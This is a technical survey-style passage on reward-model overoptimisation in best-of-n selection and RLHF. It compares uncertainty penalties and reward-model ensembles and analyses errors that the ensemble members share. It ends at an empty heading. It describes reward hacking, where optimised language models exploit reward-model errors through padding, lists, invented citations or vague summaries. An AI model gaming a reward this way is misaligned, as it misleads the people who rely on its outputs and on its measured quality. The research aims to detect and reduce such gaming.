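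The experiment used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The features were the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, supplied the gold reward.

| n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, LCB rule |
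|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The LCB rule scored 1.7 to 5.7 points higher at every n, though Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. But the gold reward fell by about 50 points from n = 40 to n = 128 with or without the penalty, so the rule did almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues also added the penalty to three other selection rules, which already favoured longer or more typical answers, and it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons.

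Their test of whether one answer is better than another adds the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both scores depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated even if the texts are independent. In one example, the scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. If the two answers have similar features, the correct interval is narrower, because the errors common to both scores partly cancel in the difference.

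### Widths for a whole network

Developers normally train more than the last layer of a reward model, so the features change during training. The Laplace approximation extends the linear formula to this case. It treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution that is narrow in directions where a small change would make the fit much worse and wide in directions where it would barely affect the fit.

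Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used this method with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. After ordinary training, they approximated the score as a linear function of the added weights. The width is then

width = √(gᵀ H⁻¹ g)

where g contains the derivatives of the answer's score with respect to the added weights, and H measures how sharply the fit worsens as those weights change. The derivatives take the place of the features φ, and H takes the place of Σ. The width covers only the added weights, and only settings close to the trained ones.

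They tested the method in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-million-parameter reward model, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Penalising by the Laplace width gave considerably better results, and adding the penalty to an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. This is early evidence that a width from a single network can reduce overoptimisation, but the reward model was tiny, and a stronger one may make different mistakes.

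Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either the width or its square, with similar results and perhaps a slight advantage for the square. Squaring makes the penalty harsher for the most uncertain answers. When λ = 1, widths of 0.5 and 2 become penalties of 0.25 and 4. The squared version is no longer a confidence bound, and it depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling all the scores doubles the widths but quadruples their squares.

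*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian last layer, which uses the linear formula, with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It ranked the methods by counting pairs of answers whose intervals did not overlap, adding credit when the preferred answer had the higher interval and deducting it when the other answer did. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but not all. The choice of starting network often mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network's features fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model.

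All the methods produced well-calibrated bounds on the pairs that *RewardUQ* examined in detail. But the calibration measure penalises bounds only for being too tight, so very wide intervals always pass. It also averages over ordinary pairs of answers, and *RewardUQ* did not test the methods on the winners of best-of-n.

### Reward models that predict a variance

A network can also learn to output a second number for each answer, the standard deviation of its score. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained such a model on ordinary comparisons. They assumed that each score has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and averaged the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores:

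P(a beats b) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D is normal with mean μₐ − μᵦ and variance σₐ² + σᵦ²

If D has a standard deviation of 2, the win probability for a lead of 2 points falls from 88% to about 77%. During training, a larger variance reduces the loss on pairs that the network ranks wrongly and increases it on pairs that it ranks correctly. The network therefore learns to predict more variance where it often ranks pairs wrongly.

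A lead of 1.23 points with no variance would also give a win probability of 77%. Repeating one comparison could never distinguish these two explanations, so the predicted variance depends on patterns across many pairs and on the network's assumptions.

A predicted variance may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) separates ambiguity in human judgements, which a predicted variance represents, from uncertainty about the reward model itself, which Bayesian methods estimate. If 10,000 annotators split evenly over two answers, human preference is ambiguous, but the two answers almost certainly deserve equal scores. A penalty on ambiguity favours answers that people agree about, which are not necessarily the ones the reward model scores reliably.

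Sun and colleagues' penalty is the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than σ itself. This is a poor fit for best-of-n because it can increase the lead of a high-scoring answer. If λ and all the standard deviations are 1, an answer with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while an answer with a mean 4 points higher has an overlap of 0.14, so the penalty adds 0.86 points to the higher answer's lead. Sun and colleagues used the penalty in reinforcement learning, where quality peaked higher and declined later than with an ordinary reward model.

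*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), also about reinforcement learning, predicts an interval for each score and calibrates it with conformal prediction. Conformal methods adjust intervals until they cover a chosen share of held-out cases, such as 95%. The guarantee holds on average over cases like the held-out ones, so it would still hold if the intervals failed for every answer in the highest-scoring 1%, from which best-of-n selects many of its answers.

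### Narrow intervals around a wrong model

All the parametric widths assume that some setting of the weights describes the true reward correctly. Suppose an answer of length x has a true reward of 2x − x², which rises until x = 1 and then falls. A reward model that can only multiply length by a constant is trained on 10,000 ratings of answers with x = 0.5. Their true reward is 0.75, so the model learns a slope of 1.5. It gives an answer with x = 2 a score of 3, although the true reward is 0. If the ratings' noise has a standard deviation of 1, the width at x = 2 is only 0.04, so the error is 75 widths. Four times as many ratings would halve the width but leave the error unchanged.

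Consistently wrong labels have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the verdicts in their training data. Their model's uncertainty rose until half of the verdicts were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. This is reasonable for a measure of disagreement among labels. But if annotators regularly prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, more of their verdicts will make the reward model more confident in overrating flattery.

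The widths measure similarity only in the features the network computes. If those features do not distinguish an invented citation from a real one, two answers that differ only in this respect get the same score and width, so no penalty weight can separate them.

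## Penalising disagreement among several reward models

Reward models trained separately may learn different features. If one gives a low score to an answer with an invented citation and the others do not, the gap between their scores shows that the answer is hard to score. Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and use the spread of their scores for one answer, called the disagreement, as the width in the LCB rule. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

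### From training to selection

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train k reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds.
2. Put their scores on a common scale.
3. Score each of the n candidate answers with every model.
4. Combine the k scores for each answer into one number.
5. Return the answer for which that number is highest.

The seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Training each member on a different random subset of the data would make the members differ more, but Coste and colleagues trained every member on all of it because training on less data produces a worse reward model.

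Different seeds lead to different scores mainly where the comparisons leave the score undetermined. In the earlier example, length and detail almost always went together in the 100 rated answers. Suppose each member starts from random weights and its training includes a mild pull back towards them. *RewardUQ* uses such a pull to keep its members apart. After least-squares training with a pull of strength 1, only 0.5% of the members' initial differences over length and detail combined remain, but 20% of their differences over length as opposed to detail do. The members therefore give similar scores to long, detailed answers but disagree about padded ones.

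### Five ways to combine the scores

Let m be the mean of an answer's k scores, v their variance (the average squared distance from m), and s = √v their standard deviation. Researchers mostly use one of five rules. The table shows each rule's result for three answers, each scored by five reward models.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 0.2, 2.8 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.1, 2.4, 2.0 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 4.6, 2.0 |
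| Mean, m | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| Median | 2.90 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| m − λs, with λ = 1 | 1.30 | 2.06 | 1.30 |
| m − λv, with λ = 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.19 | 1.79 |

A beats B by 0.2 points on the mean and by more on the median, which doesn't depend on how far the outlying score lies from the rest. B wins under the minimum and both penalties. As λ increases, the choice switches from A to B at about 0.21 with the standard deviation penalty and 0.17 with the variance penalty.

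The method is meant for cases like answer C, in which one reward model greatly overrates a mediocre answer. Both penalties treat A and C alike, since the spread is the same whether the outlying score is high or low. Rejecting A is correct if the fourth model is the only one to detect a real fault in it, but if that model has made a mistake, the penalty discards the better answer.

Taking the minimum score amounts to an LCB rule whose λ varies from answer to answer. With five scores, the minimum always lies between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations below the mean, and the implied λ is 1.99 for A and 0.63 for C. The penalty also tends to grow with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the distribution's mean, and the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 below.

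The standard deviation has the same unit as the scores, while the variance has the square of that unit. The size of the variance penalty relative to the scores therefore depends on their scale, as it does with the squared Laplace width. If all the scores in the table were ten times smaller, the variance rule with λ = 0.5 would pick A over B, by 0.234 to 0.220, while the standard deviation rule would still pick B. A value of λ that works with the variance of one ensemble may make the penalty far too weak or too strong for another.

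### Removing each prompt's constant

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, each reward model's scores for a prompt include its own arbitrary constant. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks the answers, because they shift every answer's mean by the same amount. They can change the result under the other four rules.

Suppose the fourth reward model's constant for this prompt were 3 points higher. A would score 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2 and 2.8, and B would score 2.2, 2.3, 2.1, 5.4 and 2.0. The fourth model would still score B 2.2 points above A, and A's mean would still be 0.2 higher than B's, but the models would now seem to agree about A and disagree about B. Ranking by the minimum score would select A by 2.8 to 2.0, and ranking by the mean minus one standard deviation would select it by 2.86 to 1.50.

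Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constants during training by adding a small multiple of (s(a) + s(b))² to the loss for each pair of answers. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that shifting each model's average score over all prompts to zero still leaves constants for individual prompts, which inflate the measured disagreement.

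In best-of-n, one can also remove the constants exactly after training by subtracting each member's average score over the n candidates for the prompt. The spread then measures how much the members disagree about how much better an answer is than the average candidate. This method needs a reasonable number of candidates, since with only two, both would have the same spread and the penalty could not affect the choice.

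### The first large test

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design but used openly available networks, mostly from the Pythia family. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Using ensembles of five reward models, they compared the mean, the minimum and the mean minus λ times the variance, for n up to 12,500.

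With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the plain mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. The researchers found overoptimisation hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise.

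Some of the single reward models overoptimised and others did not, although they differed only in their seeds. The loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones would, and the model with the highest loss was one that did not overoptimise. A developer who trains just one reward model therefore risks getting one that overoptimises, and using an ensemble reduces this risk even without a penalty for disagreement.

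The win rates show more clearly how much the penalty itself contributes. Each is the percentage of prompts for which the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice, at n = 12,500 and with noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |

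A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Averaging accounts for most of the gain at every size, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points.

The penalty was more useful in reinforcement learning, where training repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. With noisy labels, it raised the win rate from 50.8% to 59.0% for the smallest reward models and from 56.2% to 63.1% for the largest. A likely reason is that best-of-n can only pick from what the base model writes, while reinforcement learning can move the language model towards answers that the ensemble overrates. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when they trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1.

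In reinforcement learning, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation on its own. Each did when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) on the KL divergence from the starting model. Preventing overoptimisation with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward a lot.

### Averaging or penalising?

Averaging the reward models' scores can greatly improve the selected answer even without a penalty. In the first section's example, true rewards and errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was 2.3 points better than the average answer. If five reward models had independent errors of that size, the error of their mean would have a standard deviation of only 0.45, and the highest-scoring answer would be 3.0 points better than average. A penalty for disagreement would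 only add noise here, because the expected disagreement is the same for every answer.

Later best-of-n experiments also suggest that most of the benefit comes from averaging. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three reward models to choose among 50, 100 or 200 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, and repeated the experiment ten times. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with answers from an older model. Choosing by the mean score of the ensemble consistently beat using a single reward model. Subtracting λ standard deviations from the mean made no significant difference for any λ they tried.

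Afrin and Shihab used five evaluator models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems. The best single evaluator selected a correct answer to 9 problems and the mean of all five did so for 12, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. The one-problem difference between the mean and the last two rules could easily be chance. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the test provides little evidence about choosing among mostly good answers.

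The penalty may have little effect partly because three or five scores give a poor estimate of the spread. Suppose that an answer's scores come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The sample standard deviation (dividing by k − 1 in the variance) will fall below 0.3 by chance for about 14 in 1,000 such answers with five members, and 86 in 1,000 with three. These answers look more reliable than they are, and an LCB rule favours them, so the widths also suffer from a version of the optimizer's curse.

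*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* directly tested whether disagreement among reward models is a sign of unreliable scores. It compared ensembles with other methods by measuring the accuracy of the scores each method rated most reliable. Ensembles generally did better than picking answers at random, but not consistently across three datasets, and the paper's own calibrated intervals did better still.

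The evidence from reinforcement learning is more favourable to the penalty but less consistent. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found marked overoptimisation when they trained a summarisation model on the ensemble mean, but it disappeared when they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation in combination with a KL penalty. They warn that the penalty can lower the scores of good answers too much when those answers are only slightly unusual.

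Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained worse results with larger networks in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and their gold model had 8 billion. As baselines for their own method, they tried four-member ensembles, using either the minimum of the members' scores or a variance penalty. Most of the baselines still overoptimised, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the members overrated the same unfamiliar answers.

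The plain mean can fail even when the evaluators are different kinds of model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different families. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five separate 7-billion-parameter reward models has 35 billion parameters in total. To save memory, the members can share most of a network. In the design that uses the least memory, each member has its own final linear layer, with only a few thousand parameters, and shares everything else. A single pass through the network then produces all k scores.

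With this design, the members may be too similar. If developers freeze the shared network and train only linear layers with a little regularisation, the loss has a single minimum, and every member converges to it whatever its seed. The disagreement then disappears even for answers that the data barely cover. *RewardUQ* avoids this by replacing the linear layers with small nonlinear networks and pulling the members towards different starting weights.

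A compromise is to give each member its own LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on a shared network. The five adapters that Zhai and colleagues trained for a 7-billion-parameter network together equalled 1.25% of its parameters. But LoRA saves more memory than computation, because the added weights change the calculation inside the network, so each member needs its own pass through it.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a shared network with separate linear layers worked as well as a full ensemble in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that this design was less effective in best-of-n than either separate models or LoRA members, which did about equally well. The comparison was not entirely even, because they trained the LoRA ensemble in two stages on different datasets. In *RewardUQ*, LoRA members did better than small separate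 output networks when the starting network was a general language model.

Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike to give a useful width. Their disagreement rose quickly early in reinforcement learning and then hardly distinguished good answers from overoptimised ones. Adding a term to the loss that rewards differences between the members' weights made the disagreement rise more steadily. But the widths then depend on the strength of this term, which has to be chosen. The loss also depends only on the members' average score, so no single member has to fit the comparisons. The resulting spread can serve as a warning, but its size has no obvious statistical meaning.

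Merging the members into one network saves even more. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by averaging the weights of several reward models. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean of the members' scores. Full networks are not linear, but the method relies on the observation that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can usually be averaged without losing accuracy. *UMM-RM* (2025) also produces a merged model, starting from a network with several parallel parts. A merged model returns one score, so it cannot supply a disagreement penalty. This may matter little for best-of-n, because much of the benefit comes from averaging.

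### Choosing the penalty weight

Coste and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 because it gave the best gold reward, but they found that most reasonable values worked well. Zhang and colleagues' results were similarly insensitive to λ. This insensitivity is convenient, but we would also expect it if the penalty seldom changed which answer is selected.

Outside such experiments, there is no gold model for choosing λ. *RewardUQ* chose its settings using held-out comparisons. It discarded poorly calibrated settings, then ranked the rest by the same criterion it used to rank the methods. But λ has to work for the highest-scoring of n answers rather than for ordinary pairs.

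A more direct method is to take prompts whose answers can be judged by people or automatic tests, run best-of-n at the intended n, and compare the winners under several values of λ, including zero. Trying another λ takes little extra compute because the k scores for each answer stay the same, though any new winners need judging. But the differences are small. If two values of λ lead to different outcomes on 5% of prompts, and one of them solves one percentage point more, that advantage reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 prompts. A developer who cannot run such a test has little basis for preferring one moderate λ to another, or to the plain mean.

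### Several small reward models or one larger one

Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles need little compute because they only require fine-tuning a pretrained network several times, whereas a larger reward model requires more pretraining. This argument is weaker if someone else has already published a larger network. They also found that ensembles helped at all three model sizes and with different amounts of training data, so an ensemble adds to the benefits of scale. These results do not show whether an ensemble or a larger model is the better use of a fixed budget. Five reward models with 44 million parameters each have 220 million in total, and the study did not include a single model of that size.

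Zhai and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal memory. Five LoRA members on a 7-billion-parameter network predicted 71.0% of held-out preferences correctly, or 72.0% with the term that makes the members differ. A single reward model of the same size, with all its weights trained, was correct on 68.5%. But they did not report the accuracy of a single LoRA member on its own, so some of the gain may come from LoRA rather than from averaging.

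Whether an ensemble is worth its extra computation also depends on the size of the base model, because that computation could instead be used to generate more answers. Both generating and scoring take computation per word roughly proportional to the network's size. With Coste and colleagues' base model of 1.4 billion parameters, scoring each answer with five 44-million-parameter reward models adds about 16% to the computation needed to generate it. Scoring with five 1.3-billion-parameter reward models takes more than four times as much computation as generating the answer. The same total computation could generate almost three times as many candidates and score them with a single reward model of that size. But if the selection overoptimises that reward model, the extra candidates can make the result worse.

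Adding members to an ensemble also brings diminishing returns. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four and usually little from four to five. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, if the members' errors average out to zero, a language model trained on the mean score of k reward models falls short of the best achievable true reward by an amount that shrinks at a rate of 1/√k. Halving that shortfall therefore takes four times as many reward models.

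## When the reward models share the same mistakes

Adding reward models to an ensemble removes only the errors that differ between models. If every model overrates the same answer, their average overrates it too, and a disagreement penalty subtracts almost nothing.

Suppose the candidates are answers A and B from the previous section and a fourth answer, D, a fluent reply that relies on an invented citation. D's true reward is 0, but the five reward models score it 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0. All five combination rules then pick D. Its mean and median are 3.00, its minimum is 2.90, and its penalised values are 2.94 with the standard deviation and 3.00 with the variance. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean increases D's lead over A from 0.6 points to 1.64, because the reward models' scores vary more for A than for D.

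### Shared and individual error

For any one answer, the reward error of member j has two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

For any one answer, the shared error c is the same for all k members, while the individual error uⱼ differs from member to member. Suppose that c and uⱼ are independent and average zero over the base model's answers, that each member's total error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared error can change the ranking because its value varies from answer to answer.

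Averaging the scores leaves c as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by k:

variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Disagreement depends on how far the scores lie from their mean. Every score contains the same true reward and the same c, so both cancel when the mean is subtracted, and only the individual errors remain:

expected variance of the scores = σ²(1 − ρ)

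This formula applies when the variance is computed with the divisor k − 1. With the divisor k, as in the previous section, the result is (k − 1)/k times as large. Afrin and Shihab derive both quantities and point out that the two measure separate parts of the error. The table gives the square roots of both quantities for five members with σ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Error of the mean | Disagreement |
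|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

As the correlation between the reward models' errors rises, their mean becomes less accurate while their disagreement shrinks. With ρ = 0.8, the mean of five models is typically off by 0.92, but their disagreement is only 0.45. Using 500 models would reduce the error only to 0.89.

The mean of k reward models whose errors have correlation ρ is about as accurate as the mean of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models, or about 1.2 for five models with ρ = 0.8. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's.

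In the previous section's example with 1,000 candidates, averaging five reward models with independent errors raised the winner's advantage over the average answer from 2.3 to 3.0 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the advantage is only 2.4 points, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

### When a larger penalty weight helps

If ρ is the same for every answer, a disagreement penalty can still work. The disagreement is then too small by the same factor for every answer, about 2.05 for five members with ρ = 0.8, so it still ranks the answers correctly by expected error. Multiplying λ by 2.05 gives exactly the penalties that the correct widths would give. This is the best case for the penalty, because a developer who tunes λ on judged answers corrects for the shared error without having to measure it.

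The correction fails if ρ varies between answers. Suppose the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.2 for concise answers and 0.95 for padded ones, with σ = 1 for both. The mean score is typically off by 0.60 for a concise answer and 0.98 for a padded one, but the disagreement between models is 0.89 for the concise answer and only 0.22 for the padded one. For any positive λ, the LCB rule therefore subtracts four times as much from the concise answer's score, even though that score is more reliable. Raising λ increases the difference between the two penalties.

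A correlation that varies in this way is plausible. If the training comparisons contain little information about some feature, the random seed determines how each reward model treats it, and the members' scores differ. If the comparisons consistently favour padding, every member learns to reward it. Best-of-n then tends to return padded answers, since they have a high mean and a small penalty.

### Measuring the shared part

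No calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If five reward models all give an answer a score of 3.0, its true reward could be 3.0, or it could be 0 with every model scoring 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any amount to an answer's true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged.

*Wrong Together* (2026) found the same problem in language models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. About 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was common to all of them. Correcting every simulator by the same offset, estimated from countries with known answers, reduced the mean absolute error from 0.194 to 0.129 but did not change the disagreement between simulators.

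Measuring shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as an expert's rating. But an error in the rating also looks like shared error, because subtracting the rating from every model's score puts the same mistake into each result. If the error in the models' mean score has a variance of 0.84, and the rating's error has a variance of 0.5 and is uncorrelated with it, the measured variance will be 1.34.

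Afrin and Shihab propose using two ratings of each answer whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors. For each answer, they calculate the error of the reward models' mean score against each rating and multiply the two results. They then average the products across answers. The ratings' errors cancel on average, but such ratings are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two judge models from different families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

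A logical check can sometimes reveal shared errors without ratings. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of language models to judge claims and their opposites, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one, and the check can detect this without anyone knowing which claim is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A similar check for reward models could use pairs of answers of which only one can be right, but it would not detect shared errors about qualities such as tone or length.

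### The influence of pretraining

Members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, and researchers suspected early on that this causes them to share errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to compare summaries. Each member had a new output layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. The researchers generated the training labels with another reward model so that they would know the correct probabilities.

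The members' disagreement about a pair only weakly predicted the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members. In a separate experiment with human labels, labeling the pairs with the most disagreement improved the reward model no faster than labeling random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained network.

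Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed in random seed, which determined their starting weights and which texts they saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

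The 25 reward models looked interchangeable on held-out data. The largest ones predicted 71.4% of human preferences between Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more in how they scored the summaries that best-of-n selected. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of 64 summaries and the others to score that summary. The table gives the average scores.

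| Size of each reward model | Score from the model that chose | Same pretraining, other fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When one of the largest reward models chose a summary, it scored that summary 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 points higher than models with the same pretraining did. At the two smaller sizes, the gap with same-pretraining models was less than a third of the gap with different-pretraining models. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the overestimate that a more varied ensemble can detect.

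The true overestimate may be even larger. An unselected summary scored 0.67 on average with the largest reward models, so the selected summary gained 1.68 points even under the models with different pretraining. Some of that gain may be an error shared by all 25 reward models, since they were trained on the same human comparisons.

### Averaging against penalising, again

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared the same pretraining, while those of a pretraining ensemble had different pretraining. The win rates below are the percentages of prompts for which a larger reward model rated the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the base model, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue. "Penalised" means the mean minus one standard deviation.

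| Task and size | Single | Fine-tuning, mean | Fine-tuning, penalised | Pretraining, mean | Pretraining, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
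| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging. With the largest reward models, using the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble raised the win rate for summaries from 85.3% to 87.3%, and varying the pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Subtracting the standard deviation then reduced it to 89.5%. The penalty helped in only three of the twelve comparisons in the table, all on summaries with the two smaller sizes of reward model, and never by more than one percentage point. On dialogue with the largest reward models, it lowered the win rate by almost two points.

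The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models on both tasks. Varying the pretraining gave a significant further improvement on summaries but not on dialogue.

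These results fit the formula for the variance of the mean, in which averaging reduces variance more when ρ is lower. But the improvement requires several separately pretrained models. Most developers fine-tune an existing language model and cannot afford to pretrain five, although Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained networks for others to use.

### Mistakes that every member made

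Even the pretraining ensembles shared mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by inspecting what a language model wrote after reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean score. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, but after training, about half of the model's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended this mild preference far beyond the lengths in the data. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

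Training on any single member led to similar changes, so a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but can be too confident far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. They suggest measuring distance from the training data instead, which is the basis of the penalties on unfamiliar answers.

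These unanimous errors appeared under reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. Best-of-n can amplify a habit only if the base model already has it, but a habit as common as writing lists easily meets that condition. If 8% of a base model's answers were lists, a set of 64 candidates would contain at least one list more than 99% of the time. But summaries twice the usual length may be too rare for best-of-n to find.

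Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic, concluding that ensembles with a conservative rule can practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n. Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Their gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so any bias it had toward lists would have counted as true quality. The label noise they added was random, so it had no pattern for reward models to learn and extend to new answers, whereas human annotators have consistent habits that every reward model can learn.

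The two studies also applied reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the reward during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model roughly to convergence for each weight of the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a model measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the reward as fully as it could at that distance from the starting model. Both studies found that ensembles improve best-of-n, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains.

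The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues about growing ensembles also covers members whose errors do not average out to zero. Suppose each member is an independent run of the same training procedure, and let r̄ be the average score an answer would receive over all possible runs. If a language model is trained optimally on the ensemble's mean with a KL penalty, its true reward approaches that of a model trained the same way on r̄, at the same rate of 1/√k. If the training procedure is biased, the true reward therefore converges to that of a model optimized for the biased scores. In best-of-n sampling with enough members, the mean score is nearly equal to r̄, so the procedure returns the candidate with the highest r̄, even if its true reward is low.

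### Combining models from different developers

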